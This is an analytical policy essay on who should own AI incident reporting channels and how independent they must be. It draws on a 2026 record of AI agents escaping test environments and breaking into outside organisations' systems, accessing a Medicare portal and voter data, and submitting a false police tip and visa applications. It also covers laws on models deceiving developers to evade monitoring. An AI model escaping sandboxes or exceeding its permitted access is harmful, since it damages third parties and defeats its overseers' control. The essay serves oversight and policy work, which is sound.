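# Who should own AI incident reporting channels, and how much independence matters

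## What a reporting channel is and what it means to own one

A reporting channel is a way for a person or an organisation to report a failure or a danger to someone expected to act on it. Hospitals have them for wrong doses and misread scans, aviation has several, and many large companies keep a telephone line for employees who suspect fraud. Similar channels are now being set up for artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI companies take reports from users, researchers maintain public databases of AI failures, and a few governments require developers to report certain events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists four jurisdictions that had such a requirement for general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea.

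The owner of a channel is whoever sets its rules, controls its data and decides what to do with the reports. For AI systems, the main candidates are the company that built the system, a government body, and a third party. The choice matters because the owner largely decides who learns about a danger and what happens next.

The owner of a reporting channel decides which events it accepts. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that someone had set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) give the example of an AI system that makes a political deepfake for a user, which social media platforms take down before it spreads. Definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident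 Governance* that the EU's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, use the word "incident" only for events that have already caused harm, while the editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, also accept events that nearly caused harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents had harmed nobody, so an owner who accepted only harmful events would have turned those reports away.

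### From the report to the repair

Suppose an engineer at an AI company is testing a coding agent, an AI system that carries out long programming tasks by itself. She sees the agent take a colleague's password from a log file and use it to access a server unrelated to its task. Nothing breaks, but she fills in a form to report what happened.

Someone has to handle intake, which means receiving each report and deciding whether it falls within the channel's scope. Intake includes filtering out spurious reports, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists as a separate component from collecting reports and responding to them. Channels still need to take reports from people even where monitoring is automated. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

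Someone also holds the engineer's name and can keep it, delete it or pass it on. The engineer will probably care more about what happens to her name than about anything else on the form.

The next step is investigation. The form describes what the engineer saw, which is seldom enough to establish why it happened. An investigator also needs the agent's activity logs, the permissions it held, and the record of who approved them, and nearly all of this is inside the company. The step after that, if there is one, is correction. The company can narrow the agent's permissions or retrain the model. A regulator might order it to, while an outside body without legal powers can only recommend it. Finally, someone decides whether to inform the engineer, other companies with similar agents, or the public. Wei and Heim distinguish sharing a report with trusted parties from disclosing it to everyone, and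 both of these from an audit or a penalty. Everything after intake is called follow-up, from the reply to the engineer to the warning for others at risk.

Each of these steps can have a different owner, and in older industries they often do. The US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that takes reports of chemical spills and railway accidents, then passes them to the environmental or railway regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents but has no regulatory authority over the companies involved. For the engineer's form, a law firm could do the intake, a non-profit could hold her name, the company's own safety team could investigate, and a government agency could publish a yearly summary. A proposal that names an owner only for intake leaves the ownership of the other steps undecided.

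The later steps are also harder. Liam Donaldson, patient safety envoy for the World Health Organization (WHO), judges in the foreword to WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) that health systems' reporting schemes have done best at tracking patterns and spotting new sources of risk. Turning reports into lasting reductions in risk "has proved much more difficult". He adds that other industries have found the usual responses, such as new guidelines, one-off training and alerts, to be weak.

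### Owner, operator and funder

A channel's operator receives and processes reports day to day, and its funder pays for it. Filling either role does not necessarily make someone the owner, although people often assume it does. A company hotline illustrates the difference.

When a company hires a contractor to answer its hotline, the contractor is the operator, but the company remains the owner and funder. The contractor writes up each call, leaves out the caller's name if asked, and sends the write-up to the company's compliance department. The company sets the rules on what the contractor forwards and to whom, decides whether to investigate, and can hire a different contractor the next year. This arrangement gives callers real protection because no colleague hears their voices, but neither they nor the contractor has any say over what happens to the report.

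A contract can also hand over much more than the job of answering the telephone. The standard case is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for. The powers the funder kept are a better basis for judging any such arrangement than whose name is on it.

### Who is reporting on whom

Reports also differ in whose conduct they expose.

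People sometimes report their own errors. The pilot who misheard a clearance and the nurse who gave the wrong dose know things nobody else knows, but they fear being punished for the error. In Donaldson's view, when hospitals punish errors, staff become too frightened to admit mistakes, nobody learns anything, and the next patient faces the same hazard. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to use a timely report, or at least not to use it fully, to punish the person who made it. Such promises seem to matter. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians expected to report more if courts could not obtain the reports.

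A person may instead report her employer. An engineer who believes that managers released a model after skipping a required safety test has made no error herself, so a safe harbour for people who report their own errors does not protect her. She fears being dismissed, or being quietly shut out of other jobs in a small industry. She needs protection from retaliation and a recipient who does not answer to the managers she is accusing.

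A company may also report its own incidents. Its lawyers worry about fines, lawsuits and what competitors will learn. It usually cannot stay anonymous, but it can protect itself in ways that no individual can. Wei and Heim describe how US car makers, faced with unclear rules on which defect documents to hand over, told investigators that defects did not exist or did not affect safety, in one case before recalling cars for the same defects. They also warn that firms may keep fewer incident records if they expect those records to be used in court.

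Evidence about one of these three situations is weak evidence about the others, though they are easy to confuse because the same form could serve for all of them. For example, pilots freely report their own mistakes to a body that cannot punish them, but we can infer little from that about whether an engineer would report her employer to the same body, and even less about whether the employer would report itself.

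Users and bystanders also report incidents, and they tend to report to the organization closest to them. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. An outside channel for the public is therefore at a disadvantage, because people have to know that it exists before they can use it.

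### Duty and secrecy

Reporting is mandatory when a law or other authority requires it and may penalise silence, and voluntary when staying silent has no formal consequences. Mandates mostly fall on organisations and mostly concern serious harm, such as deaths in hospitals or collisions between aircraft. Voluntary channels collect the rest, including most near misses. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University calls for both kinds of reporting for AI, along with a channel open to the public, and argues that none of the three is adequate alone.

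A mandate does not guarantee reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that compliance is low even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. Loopholes in a mandate's wording can also reduce reporting. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their rules on reporting data theft, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite.

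Only the channel's operator knows who filed a confidential report, while nobody knows who filed an anonymous one. Anonymous reporting requires less trust in the operator, who has no name to leak. But investigators can't call the person back to ask which server was involved, and Wei and Heim note that this can make follow-up difficult or impossible. They also find that fear persists even in anonymous systems. The engineer's case shows why, because if four people were running that test, describing it would nearly identify the engineer.

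Confidentiality lets the operator stay in contact with the reporter, but the reporter has to rely on the operator to keep their identity secret. If an employer or a court can pressure the operator to reveal it, the promise of confidentiality protects the reporter only to the extent that the operator can refuse.

### The several kinds of independence

Independence means that a channel is separate from a party with a stake in the report. There are several such parties, so a channel can be independent of one and wholly dependent on another. Much of the disagreement about "independent reporting" comes from people having different parties in mind.

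Most people first take independence to mean independence from the organisation being reported on. CSET uses the word in this sense when it recommends reporting AI incidents to an independent external body, and the bodies it lists as suitable range from government agencies to professional associations. A regulator's hotline clearly has this kind of independence.

The same hotline is not independent of enforcement, because the regulator that receives the report can also issue a fine. Wei and Heim find that agencies without regulatory powers generally run non-punitive systems aimed at learning, and that reporters may trust them more as a result. They add that a regulator may not want to hear about failures that make its own supervision look bad. But a body that cannot punish will have trouble holding anyone to account. Wei and Heim conclude that channels serving both learning and accountability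 are rare, because the two aims require conflicting designs, and that a government wanting both may need more than one channel.

A non-profit funded by fees from AI companies may be separate from all of them and have no power to fine anyone, but its budget still depends on the firms whose failures it records. Control over appointments can also undermine the channel's other safeguards. Whoever can choose and dismiss its head has influence over the channel that would not be apparent from its confidentiality rules.

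Finally, ownership includes control of the data and of publication. Under the EU's AI Act, serious incident reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that none of these authorities has a mandate to pool or publish the reports. Outsiders may learn nothing from such a channel, even if it is independent of the companies in every other way. The editors of public incident databases can publish what they like, but they work largely from news stories, and Wei and Heim judge that the entries often lack the information needed to learn from a failure.

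### Counting reports and counting repairs

The number of reports is a poor basis for comparing channels, because a rising count can be good or bad news. If a company's channel received 40 reports last year and 80 this year, its staff may have seen 200 dangerous events in each year but reported 40% of them instead of 20%, because they had come to trust the channel. Or they may have kept reporting 20% while the number of events doubled to 400. A better measure is the reporting rate, meaning reports received relative to the events people saw or to the number of people who could have reported. The number of events is hard to establish, however, because nobody has counted the ones that went unreported.

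Mengesha and colleagues separate a raw count of AI incidents into three factors, which are people's readiness to report, the amount of AI in use, and the harm done per use. As a test case, they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the twelve concerned individuals, three were safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Much of the increase reflects what organisations chose to publish, so it should not be read as a five-thousandfold rise in harm.

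For the purpose of choosing an owner, the thing to count is repairs. A simple relation connects them to reports:

problems fixed = events seen × share reported × share of reports that lead to a fix

The figures below are invented to illustrate the relation. In each case, an AI company's staff see 200 dangerous events in a year.

| Channel | Share reported | Reports | Share of reports fixed | Problems fixed |
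|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company channel | 20% | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Outside channel | 30% | 60 | 35% | 21 |
| Outside channel that can demand answers | 30% | 60 | 50% | 30 |

An outside channel with no power to demand answers receives 50% more reports than the company's channel but leads to three fewer repairs, because its staff can only write letters to people who may not reply. To match the company's repairs, it would need to get 40% of its 60 reports fixed. In general, a channel that receives 50% more reports can have a fix rate up to a third lower without producing fewer repairs. On these numbers, an outside channel that can demand answers leads to more repairs than the company's.

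The relation counts all events equally, although one report of a model deceiving its overseers may matter more than twenty reports of minor faults, and the reports that a company channel never receives could well be the ones that would embarrass its managers. It also treats the two shares as independent, although they probably affect each other. Donaldson lists the inability to investigate the volume of reports among the reasons health systems fall short, so a channel's fix rate may drop if reports increase faster than it can hire investigators. Fixes also influence reporting, since according to WHO, front-line staff report when, among other things, they regularly see risks to patients fall. Finally, the relation counts a repair at one company only once, even if publishing it would have spared five others the same failure.

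### The three positions

The main argument for leaving the channel with the AI company is that the company can act on a report the same day, because it has the logs, the model and the engineers. Those who favour a government body doubt that a company will act on reports that cost it money, and want a body with the power to compel both reports and responses. A third position is to give the channel to a neutral body, or to an exchange that the companies share. Its supporters hope that people will tell more to a body that neither employs nor punishes them, and that competitors will learn from each other's incidents.

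They disagree partly about values, such as how much the public is entitled to know about failures that hurt nobody. But much of their disagreement is about facts. They differ on whether employees report more to an outsider, whether the person receiving the report must be someone who cannot punish, and whether a body with no authority over a company can get anything fixed there.

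## The case for leaving the channel with the AI company

The main argument for company ownership is that an outside owner of the channel would have to ask the company for its logs and then wait for it to act. The best material supporting this argument is what AI companies published about their own incidents in 2026.

### Logs, speed, secrecy and candour

An AI company's logs record what a model did and the text it wrote while choosing what to do, and that text often makes clear what kind of failure occurred. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. In one test, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged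 to a security company, which could have seen only an attack from its side.

Anthropic's transcripts, the records of each test run, showed that the model had been told it had no internet access. The model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that the network was a simulation. Only Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the test, had the records needed to distinguish this incident from a criminal attack. The distinction mattered because a criminal attack calls for the police, while this incident required the company to secure a test environment that a misconfiguration had left online and to change how it trains the model.

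An AI company also has more records than most outsiders could search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. A regulator or non-profit could repeat this search only with the company's data and a great deal of computing power.

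An AI company can investigate an incident quickly because it already has access to its own logs. Anthropic began its search on Thursday, July 23, found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It had identified the three incidents by Friday. An outside body would have had to request the logs before it could start searching.

Another argument for leaving the channel with the company is secrecy. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product that companies use to store software packages. Until the maker repairs such a flaw, a detailed report of it is useful to attackers, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withheld the names of the affected organisations, both for this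 reason and at the organisations' request. Secrecy is a good reason to limit the number of recipients, but a weaker reason to keep reports within the company, since a government security agency can also keep them secret.

The last argument is that people are less candid when each report may become evidence in court. Engineers favour the blameless postmortem, a review that looks for causes instead of culprits, and Anthropic wrote its July account in that spirit. Wei and Heim similarly warn that firms may keep fewer records if they expect a court to read them. But company ownership does not solve this problem, because courts can usually order a company to hand over its internal records unless a protection such as lawyer–client privilege covers them. Candour depends on legal protection for the report, which a legislature could give to an outside channel as easily as to an internal one.

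That leaves access and speed as the real strengths of the case, and the events of 2026 tested both.

### Who knew what, and when

All dates below are in 2026.

| Episode | When it happened | When the company knew | When the affected party learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | July | July 20 | Week of July 13, by its own detection | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
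| Claude enters three organisations' systems | April at the earliest | July 24 | July 27, for the two Anthropic could reach | July 30 |
| Claude enters a fourth organisation's systems | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June | By September | September | By early October |
| Claude submits 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
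| Claude submits a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 or 8 | October 9 |

### Hugging Face

During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had detected an intrusion that week, run from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. The company had already gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so the authorities heard of the breach from the victim before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

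The programmer Simon Willison sets out the next four days in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On July 16 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 19 OpenAI identified an attack on its own copy of Artifactory. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials its investigators had found, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

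This counts against the argument from speed, because the company that had the agents' logs was slower than a victim that didn't. OpenAI's investigators had found the Hugging Face credentials on their own, though, so they would probably have made the connection within days even if Hugging Face had published nothing. But OpenAI's later technical report lists two earlier signs. In May the company's agents had used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage. Both events happened inside the company, and they are the kind that a near-miss channel is meant to catch.

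OpenAI's first public account, on July 21, was brief. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were calling for more detail, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that the company was "still really doing full investigation". By July 29 Hugging Face had published an in-depth report, which Forlini (2026) contrasted with OpenAI's in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI also disclosed that the agent had used exposed credentials to enter accounts at four other services (eSecurity Planet, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026). It published its full technical report on August 26, five weeks after the first post. That is not long for an investigation of this kind, but until then outsiders depended on OpenAI to learn the extent of the incident, apart from what Hugging Face could see of its own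 part.

### Anthropic's search of its own logs

Anthropic began its retrospective review two days after OpenAI's July 21 disclosure and says it did so "in response to this incident". Anthropic also calls the review proactive, which is fair with respect to the victims. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing, so neither would have reported to an outside channel. But Anthropic had had the evidence for months. It concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the tests in real time would have exposed the problem sooner.

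The fourth break-in had gone unnoticed the longest, since January. Anthropic's first search missed it because an automated agent had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to review the incidents. The planned outside review therefore led to a discovery before METR had reviewed anything.

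Outsiders still can't tell whether any employee noticed something odd earlier. Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic about the incidents on August 10 (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, his office asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had observed anomalous activity in the test environments before July 23, a question Anthropic's response had not addressed. The remedy depends on the answer. If someone noticed such activity and told a manager, the company's channel failed at follow-up. If nobody noticed, the failure was one of monitoring, because there was no report for any channel to handle.

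The July events also show that public disclosure can prompt other companies to check their own records, a benefit that a purely internal channel would lose. Hugging Face published first, and OpenAI published five days later. Two days after that, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic was searching its own records and finding break-ins unrelated to Hugging Face. If OpenAI had repaired its test environment and apologised to Hugging Face in private, Anthropic would have had no such reason to look.

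### OpenAI's list and the Medicare portal

On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more cases of agents misbehaving, along with a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*; Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). The company was also introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By October 16 the published list had reached 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), so the public typically waited at least three months to learn of a case.

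OpenAI deserves credit for the list, which includes cases that no victim had made public. But the list is also limited because it came from OpenAI. In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more cases were coming but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Altman may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could check his ranking or work out what share of all OpenAI's cases the list contained.

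Those affected may also rank events differently. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. Australia's prime minister judged the direct effects minor but still called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). For about three months, the government could not check for itself whether the effects were minor, because it did not know about the breach.

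### The visa applications and the police tip

The behaviour Anthropic disclosed in October was milder. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented sighting through the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up.

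Anthropic found the tip 72 days later. The police say they heard about it on October 7, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the same date. Anthropic says it shared the finding on October 8, "as soon as our technical review was complete". The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Anthropic's reply covers only the last nine or ten days of that delay.

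*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 non-immigrant visa applications through the department's public form. The department had processed none of them. Anthropic's own report, published on October 9, a day after the company contacted the department, described four kinds of behaviour and mentioned government websites, but named no agency. The company had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, but the public learned of the State Department's involvement from the department's official.

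The secrecy argument looks weak here. The official said nobody had hacked the department's systems, so there was no obvious vulnerability to hide, although the department may have asked Anthropic for discretion. Withholding names also keeps readers from matching one report with another. Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026) reported on October 26 that Claude had accessed voter data in the state without a human prompting it to, and that officials saw no foul play. Readers of Anthropic's October 9 report cannot tell whether Georgia was one of its unnamed cases.

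Most of the delay in Anthropic's cases came before the company discovered the incidents. It took ten weeks to find the police tip, about four months to find the first visa application, and at least six months to find the January break-in. After finding the three break-ins it disclosed in July, it took three days to notify the victims it could reach. This partly supports leaving the channel with the company, because moving it to an outside owner would shorten only the time between discovery and notice. An outsider could shorten the time before discovery only if it had the power to make a company search for incidents.

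### What the company decides not to call an incident

Google's case is the hardest for defenders of company ownership. In a test in May, also run by Irregular, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). By then, Google was one of the few major AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Google explained that it had not considered the episode misalignment. It said the model "acted appropriately" because it had mistaken real sites for part of the test and had stopped each time.

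That may be a sound reading of the model's behaviour. But Anthropic read its own July incidents in much the same way, as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and still published them. A company that owns the channel also decides what the channel is for, and these two companies made opposite decisions about telling the public despite similar events and similar diagnoses.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had criticised this discretion more than a year earlier. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. Adler told TechCrunch that the industry's transparency commitments are voluntary, so each company decides whether and when to publish. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. Like Google's answer in 2026, this defence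 relied on the company's own categories. Even when such a defence is correct, outsiders have no way to dispute where the company has drawn the line.

The developer is also not always the only party with the logs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own hacking test on Claude Mythos 5 and published its findings on August 4. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute could report this because it had run the test and held the records. Anthropic's analysis of why the model behaved as it did followed on October 23, so the developer's expertise still mattered for diagnosing the problem, though it wasn't needed to notice the problem or tell the public.

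### Two readings of the same year

A defender of company channels can point out that most of what the public knows about these events came from the companies. Anthropic tried to notify three victims of break-ins, and the two it reached had not detected them. It published within a week of finding the break-ins. Whether any law required these notices depends on thresholds that vary between jurisdictions, but some of the disclosures went to people who would otherwise never have known, and they embarrassed the company that made them. The companies also made the corrections. By October 9 Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in its report. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had set out an earlier round of changes.

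The critic's reading is that outsiders learned only what a company, a victim or a journalist chose to reveal. They learned of the Hugging Face breach from the victim, of the visa applications from a government official, and of the Gemini case because a newspaper asked. The record omits anything that no victim noticed and no company published, and nobody can estimate how much that is. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, accepted part of both readings after Anthropic's October report. Stosz found the voluntary disclosure encouraging and said it "just underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

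The critic has the stronger argument about disclosure, and the defender has the stronger one about investigation and repair. Nothing in the 2026 record suggests that an outsider could have diagnosed the registry attack or shut down the tests faster than Anthropic did once it started looking. But the people who investigate and fix a failure don't also have to decide whether it counts as an incident and when to tell its victims, which were the decisions that went worst.

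The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, reached a similar conclusion on October 9. It declared that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, calling this "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that its statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident.

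## The case for a government channel

The Super Intelligence Force declared disclosure "not optional", but no federal law clearly required it, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*. A company that ignored the task force risked little more than embarrassment. Supporters of a government channel want legislatures to add what the declaration lacked: a penalty for failing to disclose, a right to demand logs, legal protection for engineers who report, and someone with the authority to order a correction.

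### Powers that only a state has

The power to compel companies matters most for the delays that came before they knew about the incidents. Anthropic could have found January's break-in months earlier in its own transcripts, but no law required it to look. Unlike a non-profit, which can only ask, a legislature can require a company to keep such records and search them regularly.

Rep. Casar, writing as one member of Congress, could not make Anthropic say whether anyone had noticed odd activity before July 23. A regulator with a statutory right to information can ask again and fine the company if it still does not answer.

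Criminal law may not bring out the evidence when an AI system breaks into a computer by itself. Police investigating an ordinary break-in can seize the intruder's computers, but the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access. Fischer and Presta observe that when an AI system acts by itself, there is no clear responsible party. Without a suspect, there may be no criminal investigation.

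Some supporters cite national security. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts frontier AI development in the same class as civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life sciences research, and calls for a legally mandated incident regime. But the proposal covers AI systems after deployment. Anthropic's break-ins and the Hugging Face breach all happened during testing, so a regime with that scope could have missed them.

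A company willing to report an incident also needs to know whom to tell. OpenAI informed Australia of the Medicare breach by emailing a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. The company later apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

All these powers belong to the state as a whole. The offices that own the existing channels hold only some of them.

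### The channels that exist

| Channel | Owner | What companies report | Deadline | Who can see a report | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Critical safety incidents, mostly defined by death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | OES, which may pass it to other officials; exempt from public records | Attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million |
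| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | State officials; exempt from public records | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | AI Office of the European Commission | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Demands for information, tests of the model, fines, restriction or recall |
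| US federal practices of October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA | Control incidents and near misses, voluntarily | None in law | The three agencies | No new powers |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its deadline is 72 hours, and its definition is essentially the same as California's, according to Fischer and Presta.

The state laws apply to few companies. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out New York's test. Every developer of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, must report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. They can do so through a portal that the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) opened on November 10. Chip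 Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

California and New York each assign incident reports and enforcement to different offices. In California, OES receives the reports and the attorney general handles penalties, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* explains. On November 17, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, while DIGIT will oversee the reporting, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Both states also give employees some help, such as the New York attorney general's portal for AI workers, but the company is the one required to report an incident.

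California's deadline runs from the day the company discovers the incident, so however short it is, it puts no pressure on the company to discover incidents. It only limits how long the company can wait to report what it has found. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine or ten days after finding it, which would have met a 15-day deadline and missed a 72-hour one.

### Why California did not have to be told

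California officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In that breach, an AI system escaped from a test and broke into another company, which is roughly what many people would expect an AI incident law to cover.

A critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers loss of control of a frontier model and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but only if they cause death or bodily injury. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but the incident did not meet that condition because nobody was hurt.

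SB 53 does have one category of incident that requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could argue at length about whether a given incident meets those conditions.

Legislators deliberately narrowed the bill with late amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. A year earlier, Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required reports within 72 hours of events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. That wording might well have covered the Hugging Face breach. Wiener told Pho that signing the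 narrower law was a mistake.

In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the libertarian Reason Foundation defends the choice, arguing that lawmakers should base rules on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical harms. That principle is fair for deciding what companies may build, but it works less well for deciding what they must report, because reports are one of the main ways to demonstrate a risk. If companies have to report loss of control only after someone has been injured, the state will learn about it when the information is least useful.

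New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines, 72 hours instead of 15 days, do not address this because they apply only to events that must be reported. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met any of the three states' definitions.

In August, OpenAI itself urged California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before the law passed. Constantin (2026) describes this reversal in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". The breach had just exposed the gap, and supporting a fix was an obvious way to regain trust. OpenAI probably had a competitive reason too, since a company that discloses voluntarily bears the bad publicity alone, while a legal duty makes its rivals disclose as well. When OpenAI made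 its request, Google had still not told the public about Gemini's break-ins in May.

### What happened in Brussels

OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Whether it had to is disputed.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office. The Act defines an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The law firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

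The Hugging Face breach does not fit easily into any of these categories. The Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that it isn't binding. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, is more specific and gives companies two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. But the code is voluntary, and companies can comply with the Act in other ways.

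Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act's duties mainly apply to models on the European market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether they cover a model that escapes during testing. Lawyers disagree, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

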